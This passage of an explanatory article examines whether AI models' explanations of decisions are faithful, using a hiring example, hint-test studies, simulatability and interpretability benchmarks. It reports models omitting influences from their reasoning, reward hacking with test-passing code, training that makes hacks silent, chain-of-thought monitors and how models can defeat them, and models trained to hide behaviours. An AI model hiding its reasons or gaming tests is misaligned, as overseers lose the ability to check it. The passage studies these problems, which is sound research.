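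In the example with two sentences, removing the gap alone would make little difference, because the short last job would still lead to rejection in about 14 of 20 runs. The employer would have to change both facts to lower the rejection rate to around 4 in 20. It could then tell the applicant that the assistant would usually have recommended an interview if the CV had shown neither a gap nor a short last job. The EU Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this kind of answer might be enough.

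Such an answer applies only to the CVs that the employer tested. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied how much an explanation narrows down what a model might do in general. They proved that, by their definition, a single counterfactual does not narrow this down unless something else is known about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change. They reached similar conclusions about SHAP and doubt that current methods of this kind can satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act by themselves.

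Their proofs concern tabular data, but the same caution applies to text. The assistant might recommend interviewing an applicant with a two-year gap but reject the same applicant with an 18-month gap. Günther and colleagues suggest explaining a region around the input instead of a single point. The employer could test gaps of six months, one year, two years and four years, and tell the applicant where the recommendation changed.

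## Asking the model to explain itself

Changing the input can test a possible cause, but someone has to think of that cause first. A CV contains dozens of facts, and testing every combination would take too many queries. The quickest way to find possible causes is to ask the hiring assistant why it recommended rejection. Its answer will probably sound sensible, but how much we can learn from it depends on when and how the model produced it.

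### Three texts that look like reasons

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. If it contains the words "three-year gap, instructions prefer continuous employment", the model used text containing them to compute its recommendation. The words may still have made no difference if the activations already favoured rejection before the model wrote them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

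A second model writes the company's reasoning summary, and the first model's answer does not depend on it. The summary can show what was in the chain of thought, but it adds the second model's errors to any already there. If the summary does not mention the gap, the employer cannot tell whether the chain of thought included it.

An explanation the model writes afterwards, when asked, cannot have influenced its answer. The model reads the conversation, including its own assessment, and writes a likely reply to the question "why?". The assessment mentions budgets, so the reply probably will too, whatever caused the recommendation. If the employer asks again a month later, a newer version of the model may give reasons for a text it did not write. The reply can still name the real cause, but the way the model produces it does not guarantee that.

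### The case that models cannot explain themselves

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's reply to a request for its reasons is not an explanation, because the request just runs the model again. An explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the first output. If the model cannot access that information while it writes the second output, the second output cannot reflect it. According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the reason in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the stated reason still has no connection to the mechanism.

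Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the output they are supposed to explain. He illustrates their harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it.

Sarkar wants chatbots to say that they cannot explain their own behavior, and then to give arguments for and against what they wrote. This would suit the manager who approves rejections at the hiring company. Reasons for and against interviewing the applicant can help the manager judge the CV, even if none of those reasons influenced the assistant's recommendation.

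The word "cannot" is too strong, though. The model that explains the assessment usually has the same weights as the model that wrote it, so it has the same tendencies. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation for each new token also uses intermediate values computed for earlier tokens. Within one conversation, the model can therefore use some information about how it processed the CV when it writes its explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. In the addition example it evidently did not, since Claude described carrying the 1.

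Sarkar does not discuss reasoning models, but the argument extends easily to summaries of their reasoning, because a different model writes them. It applies less well to the chain of thought itself, because the reasoning model computes its answer partly from that text.

### The hint test

Researchers often test a chain of thought by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the text mentions it. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model still answers B, the hint had no visible effect and the researchers exclude the case. If it switches to C, they read the chain of thought. They count it as unfaithful if it works through the subject matter and arrives at C without mentioning the professor.

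Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they found that suggested answers and patterns in the position of the right answer swayed models, even though the models' written reasoning never mentioned these influences. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

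Both models are now old. In March 2026, Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs in total. The hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The figure was 82.6% under a second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models.

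| Model | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, second procedure | Hint-related words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

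The two procedures give such different results partly because they measure different things. Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the phrase search counted any mention of it. For hints that cited a professor, the figure was 53.9% with Sonnet and 97.3% with the phrase search. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

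DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's. The increase does not show that the model became more honest, because Young used blunter hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. Rates from hint tests are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within the same study.

The last column of the table matters most for users of closed models. On average, hint-related words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing the acknowledgement of the hint. The cause may be simpler in some cases, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of a letter and a line of justification leaves little room for anything else. Either way, someone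 who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

### Hints that arrive in emails and files

A model working as an office assistant is more likely to pick up someone's preferences from an email thread or a set of notes than from a professor's opinion in the middle of an exam question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this kind of cue on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model has access to text revealing whether the user is liberal or conservative. The text either states the preference or provides material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer it. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

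The researchers set a stricter standard than a mention. They looked at answers that took the user's side and measured how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Call this share $V$, and let $F$ be the share of all answers that took the user's side. The share of answers that followed the preference without recording the decision is then

$$U = F(1 - V)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 70% of those, then $U$ is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%.

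All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. Silent following was more common with tool results on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Asking the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because silent following became more common for preferences in the user's message.

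Gema and colleagues also gave the transcripts to another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to detect when an answer had been tailored to a preference. On their measure, 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect detection. The monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.73 with the chain of thought, and at most 0.02 lower without it. OpenAI found that reading the chain of thought helped much more with detecting cheating on tasks. This may be because a slant is visible in the answer itself, while a plan to cheat often is not.

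In the hiring case, the equivalent would be an email, retrieved by the assistant, in which a recruiter complains about people who return from long breaks. If closed models behave like these 15, they are less likely to mention that email in their reasoning than the same complaint typed into the request. Outsiders cannot check this, because the test requires the full chain of thought.

### What the hint test leaves open

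If a model's explanation omits a hint that influenced its answer, the explanation is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be accurate. Suppose a model's analysis correctly rules out A and D but doesn't settle between B and C, and the professor's opinion then leads the model to choose C. A chain of thought that includes the analysis but not the professor's opinion would be misleading about why the model chose C over B, though it could still be accurate about why the model rejected A and D.

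A mention of the hint also doesn't show how much the hint affected the answer. The chain of thought might mention the professor only in passing when the hint determined the answer, or call the hint decisive when the model would have switched answers anyway. Gema and colleagues state that their measure records whether the text reports a decision to use the preference, not whether the text caused the answer.

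Some answers also change by chance, and Young ran each question only once without a hint. Suppose 6% of answers would differ on a second run without a hint, and a third of those happened to match the suggested answer. Young would then wrongly count 2% of runs as influenced by the hint, and would mark the model down for not mentioning it. This would hardly matter for most hints. But hints claiming that the model had given the answer in an earlier conversation changed only 650 of 5,976 answers (11%), so chance could account for nearly a fifth of those changes. These hints also had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 35.5%.

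Whether a model mentions an influence may depend on the kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones. An overall rate hides such differences. A test with planted hints also doesn't measure whether the model mentions influences that nobody planted, such as a bias against employment gaps learned in training.

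### Judging explanations by what they help predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests stop working as models improve, because better models are less likely to be misled by the hints. This has not happened yet with open-weight models. In Young's study, hints changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model. But the limitation is real, because a model that ignored every hint would leave nothing to measure.

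Their alternative uses simulatability, or how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. If the explanation for the applicant's rejection is the gap in the CV, a reader should be able to predict that the assistant would treat a similar CV without the gap more favourably. If the reader's predictions don't improve, the reader has learned little from the explanation about how the model decides.

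To measure this, a predictor sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues call their measure the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the share of correct predictions. Suppose a manager predicts the assistant's recommendations on 100 CVs and gets 60 right without explanations and 72 with them. The gain is 12 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the NSG is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30, and the explanations eliminated 30% of the errors. If the manager had started at 85 and reached 97, the same 12 points would give an NSG of 0.80. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

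The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets, and each question had two possible answers. In one dataset, the models had to judge whether an employee was likely to leave soon, based on a short profile that included details such as age, department, salary and overtime. Other datasets concerned heart disease, income and whom a self-driving car should save. In most of the datasets, each question was paired with another real case that differed in at most two details. There were 7,000 pairs in total. Five AI models made the predictions.

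Explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The conclusions were the same when the researchers used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Random variation in the models' answers limits how high the NSG can go, but it explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, the NSG was 35.6%, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

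Results ranged from an average of 42.8% on diabetes to 6% on the self-driving car dilemmas. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

For the ten models listed in the paper, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, with the smallest models doing worst. When the task was to predict income, these failures were more common if the pair differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race and age had little effect. The researchers think the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts, and are not generally hiding bias. This offers employers limited reassurance, because a hiring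 assistant has to explain how it uses education and work history.

### Does the model know something about itself?

A sensible explanation might help with predictions no matter who wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
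|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was more useful than one from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Some of the advantage could come from access to the chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models do not produce one and still had an advantage. This is evidence against Sarkar's claim that a model's account of itself cannot reflect how it reached its output.

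However, the advantage is small. In every family, another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though that model had no access to the internals of the one it was explaining. Most of the benefit of a self-explanation seems to come from a good guess about why a model of this kind would give this answer. Such a guess helps with prediction, which is enough for many purposes, but it is weak evidence about the cause of a particular rejection.

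The study also covered only questions with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues describe extending the measure to free text as an open problem. Their method applies to the recommendation in the hiring assessment, but not to the choice of which jobs to mention.

### Why people gained less than AI predictors

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), published a month earlier, tested people as well as AI predictors. It used yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Participants saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered question.

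Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI predictor by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The accuracy of the 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. With 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of altered question, a 2-point difference could easily be chance. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

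The AI predictors' large gains may partly reflect how the researchers scored them. A predictor could decline to guess when it thought the first answer did not determine the second. Without explanations, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of altered question, which is worse than chance. This suggests that it often declined and that declining counted as wrong. Explanations may have raised its score by making it more willing to guess.

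Both studies found that explanations help AI predictors. They help more when they state a rule that also covers the next case. Hong and Roth found that participants did well when they could apply a criterion from the explanation to the new question. In the profiles that Mayne and colleagues used, the same few details recur, so a remark about overtime applies directly to the next employee. But an explanation of one general-knowledge question often doesn't apply to the altered version. In one case, an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs led a participant to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

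The applicant's situation combines features of both studies. CVs resemble the profiles, which favours the explanation, but the applicant reading it is a person, and neither study tested people on profiles. Until someone does, the employer should assume that an explanation will raise the applicant's confidence more than their understanding.

### How training can separate reasoning from behavior

Developers train reasoning models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may write code that passes the tests but does nothing else.

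If the scoring program checks the chain of thought and deducts points for any shortcut it finds there, the model can score better by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without writing about them. Training may favour the second option because it keeps the points the shortcut earned and avoids the deduction. This can happen even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

In October 2026, Google published measurements of this effect from a training run that had put direct pressure on the model's chain of thought (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks in which the reasoning did not mention the shortcut rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

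Anyone who monitored this model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that it was improving. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The run that showed the decline was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to Gemini 4 Argon. Such pressure can also arise by accident, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic.

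This gap can also appear without pressure on the reasoning. According to Young, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where using hints earned rewards. The models came to use the hints more, but their chains of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Explanations for users are under a related pressure, because companies train models to give answers that people like, and people like plausible reasons.

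### How well models control their reasoning

A model that could rewrite its reasoning at will might hide its reasons without any such training. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from OpenAI, reports a 2026 test of this ability. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction for writing the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence.

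The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking it, but kept doing so. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and more training. In one small OLMo model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased control slightly.

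OpenAI's result is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but it does not contradict Google's. Most of these models lack the ability to follow instructions about their own reasoning, but training gradually changes the reasoning even in models without that ability, because it adjusts their weights. OpenAI itself warns that direct training pressure on chains of thought could make them less useful for monitoring, even if models still have little control over them.

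The result may not apply to every company's models either. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its chain of thought, more than any current model, and that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the test did not exist yet. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reviews Google's safety report and concludes that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, though this lowers its performance on hard tasks.

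Writing in lowercase is also quite different from leaving out a motive. A model might fail to avoid a particular word for 10,000 tokens and still never mention that a gap in the CV counted against the applicant. OpenAI acknowledges that its tasks cover only a narrow set of ways to control reasoning, and that the results might overestimate or underestimate models' real ability to do so.

### Using the model's account as a hypothesis

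The employer can get real value from the assistant's explanation by treating it as a suggestion about what to test. The procedure needs only outside access:

1. Save the assessment and any reasoning summary. Then ask an open question, such as what in the input led to the recommendation. "Was it the gap?" is a hint, and the model may simply agree.
2. Repeat the question in several copies of the conversation, and list every reason that comes up. If privacy rules allow it, ask another company's model too, since other models' explanations are nearly as useful for prediction.
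3. Turn each reason into a prediction about an edited input. A reason such as "not a strong overall fit" predicts nothing, so ask which change to the CV would have led to an interview.
4. Add suspects that no model named, especially lines in the employer's own instructions and anything the assistant retrieved with a tool.
5. Decide in advance how large a change would support each reason.
6. Run the original request on the edited inputs, without asking for reasons, because that request can itself change the assessment.

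Suppose the assistant gives limited experience of managing budgets as the reason for rejection in eight of ten copies of the conversation, and never mentions the career gap. The CV includes six years of budget work under the heading "operations". If the assistant's explanation is right, moving that experience to the top of the CV should make rejection much less likely. The employer also tests the gap, because the applicant suspects it, and rewords the hobbies to check whether editing alone has an effect. The employer decides that a fall of 20 percentage points or more in the rejection rate would support a reason. These results are invented, and the CV has no short last job to complicate matters.

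| Version of the CV | Rejections in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| Budget experience moved to the top | 76 |
| Gap closed | 35 |
| Hobbies reworded | 79 |

The 4-point difference for budgets has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. The true effect might be as large as a 15-point fall, but even that is less than the employer required. Closing the gap cut rejections by 45 points, more than seven times the standard error. The assistant's explanation was wrong about the main cause, so the applicant can skip the finance course.

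If its instructions include a line about continuous employment, the employer should next delete that line and run the original CV again. If rejections fall to about 35, the employer's instruction caused the problem, and the employer can fix it by leaving the line out. If they stay near 80, the preference probably comes from the model, and the employer will have to add an instruction to ignore employment gaps and test whether that works.

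Even if the assistant had named the gap from the start, the employer would have needed the same runs to confirm it. The employer should then give the applicant the test result instead of the assistant's own words, because the reply may contain three or four other claims about the CV that the test would not have confirmed.

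## Using the model's internals, or an open model in its place

In the employer's runs, closing the gap cut rejections by 45 percentage points, but the runs did not show how the model gets from three missing years to a rejection. If the supplier handed over the weights, the employer could run the model itself and would gain every token probability, the full chain of thought, a version that never changes, and the ability to restart the model partway through an answer. The supplier could provide all four through its API without releasing the weights. The weights would add inside access, the ability to read and change the model's activations.

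Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its output. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that as models grow, people's understanding of them may fall further behind what they can do. How much access to a model's internals would help the employer depends on the method, because the main methods produce very different kinds of output.

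### What the main methods compute

Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. By working backwards through the network, software can calculate how much the output would change if those numbers changed very slightly. For a yes-or-no decision, the output is the difference between the scores for the two answers:

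$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{yes}}(x) - z_{\text{no}}(x), \qquad s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta(x)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $s_t$ is the token's score. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. One backward pass covers the whole CV, while leave-one-out took 420 runs. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a career gap and a short last job are each nearly enough for a rejection, the gradient can be close to zero for both, so both seem unimportant, as they did with leave-one-out.

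Relevance patching also works backwards, but at each step it divides the output's score among the values that produced it. This is meant to give steadier results where the gradient is misleading. The user again gets one score for each part of the input.

A probe measures whether the activations contain a concept that the researcher chose in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains this with a model of three neurons, whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when the text is about cats. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activations by these numbers and adds the results. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] would score 0.56 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.665, and [0.1, 0.9, 0] only 0.08, so the first text is probably about cats. A probe might detect career gaps perfectly in the hiring assistant's activations and still not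 explain its recommendations, because a model can represent a gap without using it in the recommendation.

The logit lens shows which token would score highest if the model stopped computing early. It applies the model's final weights to the activations of an earlier layer. In the customer-service example, the final weights for "look up the order" were 2.0 and 1.0. If the earlier activations were 0.2 and 0.9, the score would be 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, compared with 2.5 at the end. Doing this at each layer gives a list of likely tokens per layer, which might show that "reject" becomes the most likely token halfway through the network, but not why.

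Sparse autoencoders address a problem with reading neurons directly, which is that one neuron often responds to several things. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations $x$ as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many features at once, so only a few out of many thousands are active on any input. Another model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a label for it. For the applicant's CV, the user might get the labels "gaps in a timeline" and "formal business writing", each with its strength.

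Researchers can test a feature's label by making the feature stronger or weaker. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude then brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant. Many labels are less reliable. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Even a network with random weights can yield features that look meaningful.

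Circuit tracing connects features into a chain from input to output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that this is hard with sparse autoencoders because a feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, which leaves too many paths to follow. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating a layer with a small number of active features. Software can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones and draw a graph with features as points and contributions as arrows. Since the graph describes the imitation, someone still has to check that the original model behaves the same way.

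### Rules that the researchers planted

Nobody knows the right explanation for a real model in advance, so it is hard to tell whether any of these methods found it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to follow known rules and compared how well the methods revealed those rules.

In the car-purchase scenario, the model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to buying it. The description has ten fields: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price. A planted rule uses one to four of them. The rules are random and need not make sense, so one might recommend new cars that cost under $50,000 and used cars that cost more. Other scenarios involve choosing a film and policy violations.

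A third of the models learned only to give decisions. Another third learned to add a truthful reason, such as "yes, because" followed by the condition and price that determined the decision. The rest learned to add a false reason based on entirely different fields, so a model that decided on price might cite the car's colour and horsepower.

An agent then saw ten randomly chosen cars with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 wrote a likely rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 cars. Some agents also received the output of one inside method for the same ten cars. To ask a model for its reason, the researchers supplied its decision and the word "because" and let it continue for ten tokens. The table gives the share of decisions the agents predicted correctly, averaged over the three scenarios.

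| What the agent had besides ten examples | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
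| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any method that used their internals. Asking scored 2.4 points higher than relevance patching, but that difference could be due to chance. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching improved on the examples by about 4 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

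Some of the gain from relevance patching seems possible without access to the model's internals. The researchers also tried a simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among random trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, where it nearly matched relevance patching. The program had an unfair advantage, since an employer would not be told what form the model's rule takes. Still, the result suggests that a good guess about the form of a rule can help nearly as much as access to the weights.

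Relevance patching was better at finding which fields mattered than at recovering the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues scored each agent's list of fields with F1, which penalizes missing relevant fields and including irrelevant ones. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4% and examples alone 61.6%. But to predict decisions, an agent must also find details such as the price threshold. On rules with four fields, relevance patching predicted only 60.8% of decisions and examples alone 57.2%, not far above guessing.

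The researchers also examined why the other methods failed. In 80 of the car models, they measured what determined the score each method gave a field. Whether the field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only 2% with the logit lens, where 47% was explained by which field was being scored. The logit lens might therefore give brand a high score in every model, whether or not the model used brand to decide. The hiring assistant could have the same problem, since any competent model will represent the dates on a CV, even one that ignores gaps.

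### When an inside method only makes up for weak questioning

Zhong and colleagues designed the experiment to avoid a flaw they see in many earlier ones, which they call the elicitation confounder. If a team uses inside access to discover something that a few more questions would also have revealed, its success is weak evidence that inside access is valuable. Suppose a consultant studies the hiring assistant's activations for a week and reports that it penalises career gaps. An employer who asked one vague question might have missed this, but could have found it by closing the career gap in the CV and running it 100 times.

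They also prove a limit on what an inside method can add. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's stated explanation and $W$ the output of the inside method. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$. If $\text{Acc}$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The term $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about the decision to what the examples, the explanation and the new input already provide. If $W$ adds no information, the gain is zero. If it adds 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 7 percentage points. A fair test therefore compares a method that uses the model's internals with one that makes full use of outside access.

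The figures come from a 2-billion-parameter model with artificial rules and neatly labelled fields, and they may not carry over to a large commercial model reading free text. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That argument is fair for the logit lens, but less so for sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. Both took their features from a published set created before the researchers trained the rules into the model, so the set may have had no feature for a new rule. The researchers also had to cut the circuit traces to about 200,000 tokens so that GPT-5.1 could read them.

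The ten examples were also random, whereas an employer can run hundreds of versions of a CV and choose which fact to change in each. This makes outside access much stronger than it was in this experiment. Relevance patching had its largest lead, about 10 points, when the agent saw only three examples.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

An investigator often does not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this more open-ended task using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, some versions favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Half the models learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All had further training not to admit to it.

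The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. After limited work, it made ten guesses at the hidden behavior and succeeded if one was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In this tool, another model wrote varied text openings, and the model under investigation continued each one as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Nobody has to look at the weights to do this, but a company can block it, just as Anthropic blocks requests to Fable 5.2 that supply the start of an answer.

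Methods that use the model's internals helped less, and only with some models. On the easiest models to investigate, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. One tool, which changed the activations to push the model towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

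Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without leading the agent to the right answer. One reason was that the agent used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write the text openings itself, it never used the tool. Tools also distracted it from better ideas. In runs where the agent read summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test suspicions taken from the summaries.

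An agent can have good evidence and still ask the wrong questions. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a strong clue, features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The same method worked well on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with the features, and in 15 with text openings.

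The employer would face the same difficulty with a list of features from the applicant's CV. The feature "gaps in a timeline" is useful to someone who already suspects that the gap in the CV matters, but it could just as easily lead someone else to examine how the model reads dates. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may reduce this difficulty, and today's agents are much stronger than Haiku 4.5.

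### What developers have explained in their own models

Anthropic's March 2025 work on circuit tracing is the best-known attempt to explain individual outputs of a commercial model. The examples of the rhyming couplet and the sum 36 + 59 come from this work. t3n's *KI-Firma Anthropic will endlich in große Sprachmodelle hineinsehen können* reports that the team studied ten tasks on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Eden Biran, a researcher at Tel Aviv University who was not involved in the work, called finding circuits in such a large model a considerable engineering feat.

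Anthropic's team published only cases where the method had worked, and wrote that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The team had chosen those prompts, and they were short. A hiring assessment that includes a job description, instructions and a CV runs to thousands of tokens, so the method would probably succeed less often there.

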